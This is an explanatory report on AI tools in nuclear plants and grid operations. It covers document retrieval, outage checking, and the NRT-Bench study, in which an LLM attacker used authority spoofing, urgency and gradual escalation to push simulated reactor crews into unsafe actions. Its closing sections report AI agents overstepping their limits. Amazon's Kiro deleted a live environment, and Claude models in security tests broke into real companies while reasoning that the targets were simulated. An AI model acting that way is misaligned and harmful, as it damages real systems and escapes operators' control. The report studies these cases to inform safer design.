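Maureen Zawalick of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owns Diablo Canyon, estimated in The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) that the plant's staff spend about 15,000 hours a year looking for documents. That is the full working time of seven or eight people. The plant has about 9,000 procedures and 9 million documents, according to Reuters' *California's only nuclear plant to use AI*. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, staff recall that a problem with a single valve took 181 working days to investigate. They wanted to type "find valve X" and get the valve's whole history without knowing its special component number.

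In November 2024, PG&E announced a deal for a system called Neutron Enterprise from Atomic Canyon, a local start-up. The system has two parts. The first is a family of retrieval models called FERMI, which Atomic Canyon trained from scratch on the public records of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about 53 million pages. FERMI finds passages and writes nothing. The second part is an LLM that writes short summaries and answers from those passages. Neither The Markup nor ORNL names the LLM. Atomic Canyon had tried off-the-shelf AI tools for the search itself, but they struggled with nuclear jargon. (That was in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may cope better.)

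FERMI is close to a task-specific model. It outputs only numbers for ranking passages, and it has no channel for instructions. Its training data is public and its weights are open, so PG&E can inspect both, which is possible with very few LLMs.

The whole system runs at the plant on eight Nvidia H100 chips, without a cloud connection, to keep sensitive documents on site. Together the chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a fairly large open-weight LLM. The plant is therefore not limited to the small models that were easiest to mislead in the study of industrial documents.

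PG&E started with the NRC's public records and planned to add the plant's own documents in the third quarter of 2025. By the time of ORNL's article, the plant's director for the project was describing a search tool that was also built on Diablo Canyon's documentation. Zawalick calls the software a "copilot" and says it is not a "decision-maker". Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told The Markup there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running a nuclear plant "right now". Staff are supposed to read the documents themselves, which gives them a chance to catch a wrong summary.

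Outside oversight has been light. Atomic Canyon briefs the NRC voluntarily and has no official relationship with it. An NRC-commissioned report found fewer than 100 AI-related gaps in the agency's rules, but "no practical AI standards" elsewhere that could help fill them. The plant's state-appointed safety committee learned of the deal from the media, sent a representative on two fact-finding visits and concluded that it had no safety concerns at the time.

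In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant for US nuclear plants that uses FERMI to search industry guidance and past operating experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Operators of nearly all 94 US reactors have been offered AI this year and most have accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). If FERMI consistently misses certain kinds of documents, the error could therefore affect many plants at once.

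The uses are also growing. World Nuclear News reports that a troubleshooting assistant is in development, and executives told Utility Dive in 2024 that the software could eventually play a more direct role in operations. In The Markup, Tamara Kneese of the non-profit Data & Society accepted that AI can make document retrieval more efficient but did not trust that its use at the plant would stop there.

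### Checking outage requests in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid for about 80% of the state. Owners of power lines and generators send it a request when they want to take equipment out of service, for example to maintain it. Grid engineers call this an outage, even if nobody loses power.

CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. In that role it receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 engineering panel. Reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of analysts' time, or roughly three and a half minutes per request. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells CAISO the software, so the account is also marketing.

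OATI's AI system, Genie, began as a pilot in 2025. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes four agents being tested that July. One reads each outage request, including its free-form notes, and flags possible discrepancies using CAISO's dictionary of operational keywords. Others compare the request with similar past outages or compile nightly reports for the human reviewers. Staff can also ask Genie questions in ordinary language and get answers that refer to past requests and operating procedures.

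Genie runs in OATI's own data centres, which already held CAISO's data. OATI trained the underlying models on CAISO's past outages, dictionary and procedures. But OATI announced that the partners would "evaluate and select AI models", which suggests that they adapted existing LLMs. The adaptation helps Genie interpret abbreviations. Khuhro writes that a general chatbot asked which outages affect "COI" might take it to mean a certificate of insurance, whereas Genie recognises it as the California-Oregon Intertie, a major link between the two states.

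In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan), two CAISO managers promised that Genie's suggestions would remain advisory and that operators would keep the final decision. Genie is now in daily use. Each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and looking up a procedure takes seconds instead of minutes. Another agent now monitors critical outages continuously and raises alerts as conditions change.

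These results all concern speed. An OATI vice president told Latitude Media that time was the first measure of success the partners were working on. Khuhro's account does not include how many discrepancies Genie misses or how many of its flags are wrong.

### How retrieval reduces hallucination

An LLM that answers from memory can use only what training left in its weights. For one valve at one plant that is probably nothing, but the model may still produce a plausible answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with questions that cover general knowledge and come without any documents to consult. It calculates

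hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined or only partly answered)

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, meaning that it guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both rates cover only the questions a model could not answer correctly, so they differ from the share of all its answers that are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows.

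Retrieval gives the model something to read, so it no longer has to remember. Software first divides the documents into passages, and the retrieval model turns each passage into a list of weights, one for every word in its vocabulary. It does the same with the question. In the type of model that Atomic Canyon (2024) announced, the match between question q and passage d is, in essence,

score(q, d) = Σ wᵢ(q) × wᵢ(d)

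where wᵢ is the weight of word i. Training teaches the model to give weight to related words that the text doesn't contain. A passage that mentions only "AFW" can get some weight for "feedwater", because engineers use AFW for auxiliary feedwater, and so a question about feedwater can find it. Only the highest-scoring passages go into the prompt.

Atomic Canyon reported that, in a test based on real users' queries, the correct result was among the top five about 93% of the time and the top ten about 98% of the time. In the remaining cases the LLM receives passages that don't contain the answer. "The wrong content causes LLMs to hallucinate," Atomic Canyon's head of engineering told ORNL.

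The table combines the two sets of figures into a rough estimate of how often an assistant would guess. The estimate assumes that the LLM answers correctly whenever it has the right passage and otherwise guesses as often as it did in Artificial Analysis's test.

| LLM | Hallucination rate in the test | Guessed answers, five passages | Guessed answers, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
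| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

If an average search at Diablo Canyon takes 15 minutes, 15,000 hours is 60,000 searches a year. With five passages, the most guess-prone model would guess about 2,500 times a year and the least guess-prone about 170 times. There is no sign that either system uses any of these models. The second assumption could also make these counts too high, because an instruction to answer only from the passages may discourage guessing, or too low, because a passage that looks relevant may encourage it.

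### How retrieval still fails

The first assumption in the table is certainly too generous, because an LLM can go wrong with relevant text in front of it.

The search tool may retrieve the wrong document. Diablo Canyon has two similar reactors, so a passage about a valve in Unit 1 can closely match a question about the equivalent valve in Unit 2. According to NEI Magazine, much of the nuclear industry's record consists of scanned PDFs. The software that converts them to text can also misread a digit in a component number.

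An outdated revision is harder to spot. Successive versions of a procedure may differ in only one pressure limit and score almost identically, because the score measures what a passage is about, not whether it is still in force. Ordinary software can exclude superseded versions if the plant's database labels them reliably. But the plant can't delete them, because someone investigating a past failure needs them. Grid data goes out of date much faster. A speaker from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned on Khuhro's panel that stale data leads to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

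An LLM's answer can also omit a condition. Suppose a procedure allows staff to close a valve "provided that the second pump is available", and the proviso is at the bottom of the previous page. If the software split the text at the page break, the LLM may receive only the permission. Atomic Canyon doubled the length of text that FERMI can process at once, mainly to make searching faster, and this should also keep more conditions in the same passage as their rules. But even an LLM that receives the whole procedure can leave out the proviso when it writes a three-line summary.

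Questions about a component's history pose another problem, because answering them requires every relevant record. If valve X appears in 20 documents and the search has a 98% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the search misses one, a summary of the other 19 can be accurate in every sentence but omit the repair that explains the fault.

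A reader can catch a wrong number by opening the cited page, but it is harder to notice that a newer revision exists or that the search missed a document. Retrieved documents can also carry injected instructions, as in the tests on maintenance work orders.

### From a summary to a physical decision

At Diablo Canyon, a bad summary would have to get past several people to affect the equipment. A planner would have to copy the permission to close the valve into a work order without its condition, a reviewer would have to approve the order, and a technician would have to carry it out while the second pump was out of service. Any of them could stop the error by reading the procedure. Lauderdale argues that document search isn't risky because workers can "fall back" on the old way of searching if the AI finds nothing. That works only when the search visibly fails, because a worker who gets a confidently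 worded answer from an old revision has no reason to search again.

Errors can affect operations more directly at CAISO. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain that the information in each outage request is used in market operations and reliability studies, and warn that inaccurate or incomplete data can cause problems in real-time operation.

Suppose three identical lines carry 900 megawatts into a city, and each can safely carry 500. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any one line. With all three in service, losing one leaves a safe 450 megawatts on each of the others. Suppose the owner then files a request for work on one line and mentions in the notes that a second must also be off for an hour. If Genie doesn't flag the note and the reviewer relies on Genie, the study will include two working lines for that hour instead of one. The remaining line would have to carry all 900 megawatts.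 Operators would probably see the problem before or during the switching and postpone the work or call on generators inside the city, but they would have minutes to respond instead of the day's notice they should have had from the study.

Genie can cause this error by missing a problem, even if it doesn't hallucinate, because a request it fails to flag looks the same as one with nothing wrong.

### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

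Both operators rely on people as the final check, but there is little direct evidence on how well people catch errors in LLM summaries. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, a framework from Idaho National Laboratory, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) call human evaluation indispensable for catching "invisible failures", in which a plausible answer conceals a model's lack of knowledge. They found that automated scores for small language models trained on nuclear material did not always agree with human assessments. That is a good reason to have experts test a model before deployment, but the paper does not measure what share of errors the experts catch. Grading answers with the source open is also a different task from planning work with a summary instead of the source.

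In *Large Language Models*, Bandurin and Matevosyan, two data scientists at the Chicago utility ComEd, write that experts must always carefully review an LLM's output before anyone acts on it. But if the experts reread everything, much of the time saving disappears, and an operator gets the full saving only if people check less than they used to.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Let E be the number of requests with a serious error, g the share of these errors that Genie flags, and c the share of the unflagged ones that reviewers find themselves. If reviewers resolve every flagged error correctly, then

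missed errors = E × (1 − g) × (1 − c)

In an invented example, ten requests a day contain a serious error, and reviewers working alone find 90% of them, missing one. Genie flags eight of the ten, and reviewers catch all eight. If they still find 90% of the errors Genie doesn't flag, they miss only 0.2 a day on average. If they come to trust Genie and find only 40% of those errors, they miss 1.2, more than they would without it. Genie reduces missed errors only if reviewers find more than half of those it doesn't flag, so its accuracy alone is not enough to establish whether it makes the grid safer.

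CAISO could measure c by planting errors in copies of old requests, removing Genie's flags from some of them, and counting how many errors the reviewers find. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare their work to airport security, and airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray display.

### Comparison with predictive maintenance

A predictive-maintenance model is a task-specific model that estimates from sensor readings, such as vibration and temperature, whether a machine will soon fail. Its predictions can be checked against actual failures. If 40 of a company's 1,000 pumps failed last year and the model gave warning of 34, its recall was 85%. If it also raised 60 false alarms, its precision was 34/94, or 36%. Nobody has to judge whether a warning was well written to calculate these figures. A failed pump also produces a repair record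 even if nobody was checking the model, whereas a condition omitted from a summary usually leaves no record.

However, these figures are uncertain because failures are rare. With only 40 failures, a recall of 85% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A nuclear plant may have had only three failures of a given type in its history, which is too few to measure recall reliably. Repairs also make the model harder to evaluate, because staff who repair a pump after a warning may never learn whether it would have failed.

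Retrieval can be measured in much the same way, as Atomic Canyon did for FERMI. Summaries are harder to score, but experts can list the conditions a correct answer must contain and count the omissions. Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that nuclear AI products still had no standard tests in September 2025, and that Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory planned to publish the first comprehensive set for retrieval and LLMs.

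Operators can measure the accuracy of a pretrained model that makes forecasts, because they can compare each forecast with what later happened. CAISO is also exploring pretrained time-series models to forecast spare generating capacity across the West, and according to Khuhro it is testing them against classical methods before drawing conclusions.

### The operators' case

The operators compare these tools with the search and review they already had, which was slow and also produced errors. An engineer who doesn't know a component's special number may never find records of its earlier faults. Diablo Canyon had to prepare a licence renewal application of about 3,000 pages in a hurry after the state reversed its decision to close the plant. Zawalick told ORNL that the return on the time invested in the AI project was "very, very high", but gave no figure.

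CAISO hopes that Genie will free engineers from repetitive checks so they can do work that needs more judgement. Genie also gives operators a live map of spare capacity in each part of the western grid, which they did not have before. A senior vice president at Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors and helped pilot NIVA, told World Nuclear News that AI could help pass on knowledge between employees. If the tools find relevant records that people would have missed, they could improve safety as well as save time. To show that, an operator would have to give the same questions to staff with and without the tool and compare how many errors they make.

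## A simulated nuclear control room run by language models

The software at Diablo Canyon finds and summarises documents, while people operate the reactors. Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) are testing LLMs as operators, so far only in simulators. In *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, Cha (2026) had agents built on GPT-4o shut down and restart a simulated small reactor, a 26-step procedure. Across 100 runs of each design, the average completion rate was 66.12% for a single agent and 78.46% for a team of three agents that divided up the planning, commands and checking.

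Nobody was trying to mislead those agents. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), from KAERI and the Korean company AIM Intelligence, built a simulated control room with a crew of LLMs and measured how often an attacker's messages led the crew to make the plant unsafe.

### The crew and the plant

The crew has five roles taken from real control rooms. A senior reactor operator has the final say. A reactor operator runs the reactor side of the plant, and a turbine operator runs the side that turns steam into electricity. An auxiliary operator does minor jobs in the field, and a safety technical adviser reviews the others' decisions. In each run, the same model plays all five roles.

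The plant is a text simulation that tracks 14 quantities, such as coolant pressure and temperature, and updates them by fixed rules at every time step. The simulator uses these to work out the state of six critical safety functions: control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core, a place for that heat to go, an intact reactor coolant system, an intact containment building, and control of radioactivity. Each function is intact, degraded, or lost. A run ends as soon as one is lost, and only a loss counts as a successful attack.

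In many safety tests, a second LLM judges whether the tested model's answers are harmful. That judge makes mistakes, and an alarming answer may have no physical effect, while a polite "understood" may come with a command that drains a tank. Lee and colleagues instead measure harm in the simulator, so anyone who scores the same run gets the same result. The score is only as realistic as the simulator, which is a simplified model with no data from a real plant. The results are evidence about how a crew of LLMs handles deception, not estimates of how a real reactor would behave.

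### Ten turns to persuade the crew

The attacker cannot touch the controls or write to the crew's internal message system. It can send messages through four channels, in which it appears as:

- an outsider, such as a regulator or a member of the public
- an insider, such as a manager or a maintenance worker, whom it is impersonating
- a compromised supplier that sends bulletins and draft procedures
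- a compromised software agent that the crew consults.

A session lasts up to ten turns. After each message, the attacker receives a short summary of whether something blocked the message, how many alarms are active and whether any safety function was disturbed. It can then change its approach. Because the attacker can build up a story over several messages, the attack is closer to a confidence trick than to a single injected instruction. In the news experiment, the attacker had only one sentence and could not see the result.

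Lee and colleagues used an LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the attacker. Its strategies belong to four families: authority spoofing (falsely claiming rank or office), urgency injection (applying time pressure), gradual escalation (building trust before making the harmful request), and knowledge-driven extraction (seeking hidden information such as the crew's instructions). Almost all the losses happened within the first three of the ten turns.

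The setup lets messages from strangers reach agents that control a reactor, which breaks the rule, described earlier, that an LLM processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A designer who followed the rule would put another program or a person between the messages and the agents. The loss rates below therefore apply to a control room that nobody should build, but they are still useful for comparing models and defences under pressure.

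### 149 sessions replayed against four models

Lee and colleagues compared models on equal terms by sending four crews the same messages, in the same order, from 149 recorded sessions. In a larger experiment, they sent newly generated attacks to two of the crews.

| Model playing the crew | Replayed sessions ending in a loss | Newly generated sessions ending in a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 149 (8.7%) | 37.5% |
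| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 of 149 (11.4%) | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 of 149 (11.4%) | not tested |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 of 149 (12.1%) | not tested |

The four replay rates are too close to rank the models, because each is based on 149 sessions and has a margin of error of about five percentage points. However, none is low for a reactor. If an attack had an independent 10% chance of succeeding in each session, an attacker with seven sessions would have a better than even chance of causing a loss.

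All four models are small and cheap to run, although Lee and colleagues call them frontier models, and they are well behind the best models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A crew built on one of those would probably do better, because developers have greatly reduced prompt injection. False claims of authority may still be a problem. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's own test results, one relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is accepting claims of authorisation that it cannot verify.

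### Why newly generated attacks did more damage

The larger experiment had eight conditions, one for each combination of starting state (steady or with a small coolant leak), guardrails (on or off), and safety adviser (present or absent). The researchers ran each model through 72 sessions per condition, or 574 in total after they dropped two faulty runs.

GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function about twice as often here as in the replays, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so more than four times as often. Haiku had the lowest loss rate in the replays but clearly the higher of the two here.

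One reason is that the attacker was responding to the crew it was attacking, which a recording cannot do. If the crew asks a question that the original crew never asked, the next recorded message won't address it. Some of the recordings came from attacks on one model, so they may also suit that model's weaknesses better than the others'.

The selection of the 149 sessions probably also matters. Among other criteria, Lee and colleagues kept only sessions with at least three attacker messages, which excluded every attack that succeeded on the first or second message, and quick successes were common. The replayed set also has no sessions from the condition with a steady plant, guardrails and an adviser, where the two models differed most.

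The replays are more useful to an operator choosing between two models, because both models receive the same messages. The higher rates better indicate what a determined attacker could achieve, though a real attacker might exceed them, since they come from a single attacking model with a limited set of strategies.

Loss rates differed widely between attack families in the larger experiment. Authority spoofing sessions ended in a loss 37.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Haiku. The corresponding rates were 29.2% and 50.3% for gradual escalation, 18.9% and 34.5% for urgency injection, and 9.0% and 10.6% for knowledge-driven extraction. Even the low rates for extraction are strange, because obtaining hidden information does not by itself damage a plant. Some of these losses may have come from the crew operating the plant badly rather than from persuasion, and Lee and colleagues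 give no loss rate for a crew that was not attacked.

### The same guardrails around two models

The guardrails have ten layers, the last of which turns on the other nine. Those nine include a check on the sender's signature, a rule that two operators must agree on major actions, a requirement to cite a procedure, and a limit on how many messages one sender can submit. With all of them on, GPT-5.4 mini's loss rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, while Haiku's rose by 2.1 points.

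| Starting state | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4 mini: guardrails off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5: guardrails off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Present | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Steady | Absent | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Present | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Absent | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |
| All four | | 27.1% → 20.2% | 36.4% → 38.5% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify guardrails separately from the model they surround. They suggest that the guardrails work only when the crew's output takes a form they can recognise, such as a formatted request for an action or a citation of a procedure. Haiku seems to have put more of its harmful responses into ordinary prose, which the checks did not detect. If that is right, engineers could close part of the gap by making the plant ignore everything except correctly formatted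 commands. But they would first need to know about this pattern, which they could discover only by testing that model.

The averages are weaker evidence for this than they look. Each model's change is based on about 288 sessions with guardrails and 288 without, which gives a margin of error of about seven points for GPT-5.4 mini and eight for Haiku. The 2.1-point rise could easily be chance, and the 6.9-point fall is close to its margin of error. The two effects differ by nine points, but the margin of error on that difference is more than ten. The attacker also wrote new messages for each condition, so some of the variation comes from differences in the attacks.

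The best evidence is in the first row of the table, where the plant was steady and an adviser was present. There, the guardrails cut GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 13 of 72 sessions to one, while Haiku's rose from 24 to 31. A gap that large is unlikely to be sampling error alone, but it is the most extreme of four comparisons, and Lee and colleagues ask readers not to treat it as definitive until someone repeats it with other random seeds. The guardrails helped GPT-5.4 mini in three conditions but coincided with a higher loss rate in the fourth, which contradicts the paper's claim that the direction of the effect depends on the model and not on the configuration.

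Even on a cautious reading, the guardrails seemed to help one model but gave the other no measurable protection. A vendor's claim that its guardrails block a certain share of attacks is therefore incomplete unless the vendor names the model, and a utility cannot assume the figure holds for a different model or a new version. Repeating the test can take a lot of work, since a tester would need roughly 9,000 sessions with the guardrails and another 9,000 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of two percentage points at Haiku's loss rate.

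### Locks in code and checks by an LLM

Some safeguards in the simulated control room do not depend on any model's judgement. Before an action takes effect, ordinary software determines what authority it requires, based on the type of action, the equipment affected and the state of the plant. The software always blocks actions that would bypass a safety system, silence certain alarms or rewrite a procedure. An attacker can't get an exception through persuasion because the software doesn't use the conversation as input.

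A lock of this kind covers only the actions on its list, so a crew can still lose a safety function through a series of permitted, individually acceptable adjustments. Lee and colleagues credit a hard-coded lock with keeping losses below 15% for both models when the attacker tried to mask one type of alarm. But in the replays, the crew played by Gemma lost a safety function in 7 of the 18 sessions with that aim, so the lock did not keep the plant safe even if it never failed.

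The safety adviser is also a check, but it is itself an LLM. In runs with a steady plant and guardrails on, GPT-5.4 mini lost a function in 20.8% of sessions without the adviser and 1.4% with it. For Haiku, the rate rose from 33.3% without the adviser to 43.1% with it. In the logs, the Haiku adviser approved many requests based on false authority that the GPT-5.4 mini adviser rejected when given the same messages. An adviser that runs on the same model as the operators may well be deceived by the same false claims.

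Results were less consistent in the other conditions. During a coolant leak with no guardrails, GPT-5.4 mini's losses were 23.6% without the adviser and 40.3% with it, while Haiku's were lower with it. Averaged over all the conditions, both models' losses were about three points lower with the adviser. An LLM reviewer is probably worth having, but the size and even the direction of its effect are hard to predict, whereas an engineer can read the table behind a coded lock and know exactly what it blocks.

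*From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for industrial plants. LLM agents draft a plan for recovering from a fault, and conventional software checks it against operating limits and interlocks (devices that physically or electronically prevent unsafe combinations of actions) before any equipment moves. If no plan passes, the system falls back on a safe response. The check still needs correct data, and Xia (2026) found in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that a safety check gives no independent confirmation if it reads the same data as the agent. At Taum Sauk, an interlock designed to stop the pumps when the level gauge showed a full reservoir would have failed because the gauge had come loose.

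### Whether different models can protect each other

At least one of the four models lost in 50 of the 149 replayed sessions, but all four never lost in the same session. The published counts imply that exactly one model lost in 37 sessions, two lost in 11 and three lost in 2. Lee and colleagues describe the models' weaknesses as nearly disjoint and suggest using several models as a panel, in which an action goes ahead only if every member allows it. They calculate that a panel of all four would have had no losses in these sessions.

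With loss rates this low, little overlap is what chance alone would produce. If the four models failed independently of each other at their measured rates, the expected numbers would be:

| Models defeated by a session | Expected if failures are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 55 | 50 |
| Exactly one | 46 | 37 |
| Exactly two | 8 | 11 |
| Exactly three | 0.7 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0 |

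The models therefore shared slightly more failures than chance would predict. The overlap was still far from complete, so a panel could be safer than its best member, but this is not evidence that the models have separate weaknesses.

Random variation within each model could also explain much of the pattern. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, and Lee and colleagues ran each crew through the sessions only once. If they had run Haiku twice, it might have failed in a different set of 13 sessions the second time. In that case, four copies of Haiku would provide about as much protection as four different models, with less trouble. Replaying the sessions several times with one model would settle this at little cost.

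The panel result also extrapolates from whole sessions to single actions. A crew may have stayed safe in its own session because it never reached the dangerous decision. It might have approved that decision if another model had proposed it with a plausible reason. An attacker who knew about the panel could also look for messages that work on all its members. For example, the forced "no" in the news experiment would have defeated a panel of all five models.

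Letting any member veto an action also blocks more legitimate actions. If each of four models independently refuses 5% of legitimate actions, the panel refuses 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of them. During a coolant leak, refusing to start the emergency injection of water could cause the harm the panel is meant to prevent. Using different models makes more sense where refusing is always safe, as with a request to change a procedure, than where safety requires action.

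### A controller that nobody can persuade

A task-specific controller receives numbers and returns a control setting, so an attacker cannot give it a false order from the plant manager. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) and two universities tested this kind of controller on a real reactor in work announced in July. A model trained by trial and error helped remotely adjust the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control, so the experiment's safety did not depend on the model being right.

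A language model can also do this narrower job. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) further trained a small language model (360 million parameters) on simulated reactor scenarios to write control-rod movements for a desired power level. It came within 1% of the target in 6.0% of test runs after training on 1,000 scenarios, and in 92.0% after training on 100,000. If software fills in the request, outsiders cannot add a sentence to it. But the model handles only a single manoeuvre under normal conditions, and the researchers did not test it with faulty sensors. They present it as one possible component of a protected system, not as a safety solution on its own.

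Faulty or falsified readings are where trained models are weak. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, studied four models that estimate the pressure and flow throughout a heat exchanger from 102 inputs. On clean data the error was between 1.3% and 1.5%. When the researchers changed three inputs, keeping them within normal operating ranges, they pushed the error of the most vulnerable model to at least 30% in 94.5% of tests. For the other three models the share was between 13.1% and 25.2%. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. (The paper's abstract reports errors of 37% to 63% from changing fewer than 1% of the inputs, but in the detailed results no change to a single input pushed any model's error to 40%.)

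Like the attacks on meter data, this attack requires access to the readings, which is harder to get than a chance to send a message. But an LLM crew also reads instruments, so both false readings and false messages could mislead it, while a trained controller is exposed only to false readings.

A model without a text channel also still has people around it who can be deceived. Chae, Kim and Koo (2024), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System*, considered attacks on a trained model that KAERI was developing to diagnose faults, and worried that it might display a wrong diagnosis with high confidence and confuse the operators. An attacker could also bypass the model by telephoning the control room and claiming to be the plant manager. Human crews have training and know their manager's voice, but they get tired and sometimes obey false authority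 too. Lee, Choi and colleagues did not run their 149 sessions with human operators or with people supervising a trained controller, so their loss rates don't show whether an LLM crew is easier to deceive than the crews that run reactors now.

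## Agents that acted outside their task

In the simulated control room, an attacker had to persuade the crew to harm the plant, but an agent can also cause damage when nobody is trying to mislead it. The news classifier can only output "yes" or "no", and a load forecaster can only return a number, however wrong, whereas an agent can attempt anything its credentials and general knowledge allow, including steps its operator never considered.

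### The coding agent at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. According to The Decoder's summary of a February 2026 Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. The interruption affected one region of mainland China, according to Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages*.

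Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. An engineer had been working with a misconfigured role, and Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon did not dispute the 13 hours or the deletion, but it called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false".

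The Financial Times text, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, reports employees as saying that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

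The two explanations are compatible. An agent's expected harm is

Σ P(a) × h(a), summed over every action a that its account permits

where P(a) is the chance that the agent takes the action and h(a) is the harm it would do. Permissions determine which actions are in the sum, and the model largely determines how likely each one is. Amazon's explanation concerns the permissions, and it is right that Kiro could not have deleted the environment without them. But the same permissions are less dangerous in the hands of a conventional script, which deletes something only if a programmer has written a command to delete it. A reviewer can find that command before the script runs. Kiro's engineers had no such list to read.

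Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack points out the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. In a separate reply about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said only one involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The company admitted that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

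### Security tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic confirmed a fourth case in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts and reported it in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

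The model's task in each test was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look, and the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

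| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached a live database | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, where 15 real systems installed it, then entered a security company's systems | Noted the signs, reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and continued |
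| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person watching would have had time to intervene.

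### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as their developer intends. The models had been told they were offline, and their written reasoning often described the real systems as simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on their written reasoning.

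Its researchers had reached this view partly by resampling. They restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript, edited the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were given the same computer outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to identify them as coming from a real system.

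Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been due to chance, because it continued the attack in most of the resampled runs.

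A separate test suggests that the misconfiguration was not the only cause. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, also without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and some of these actions affected real people and organisations.

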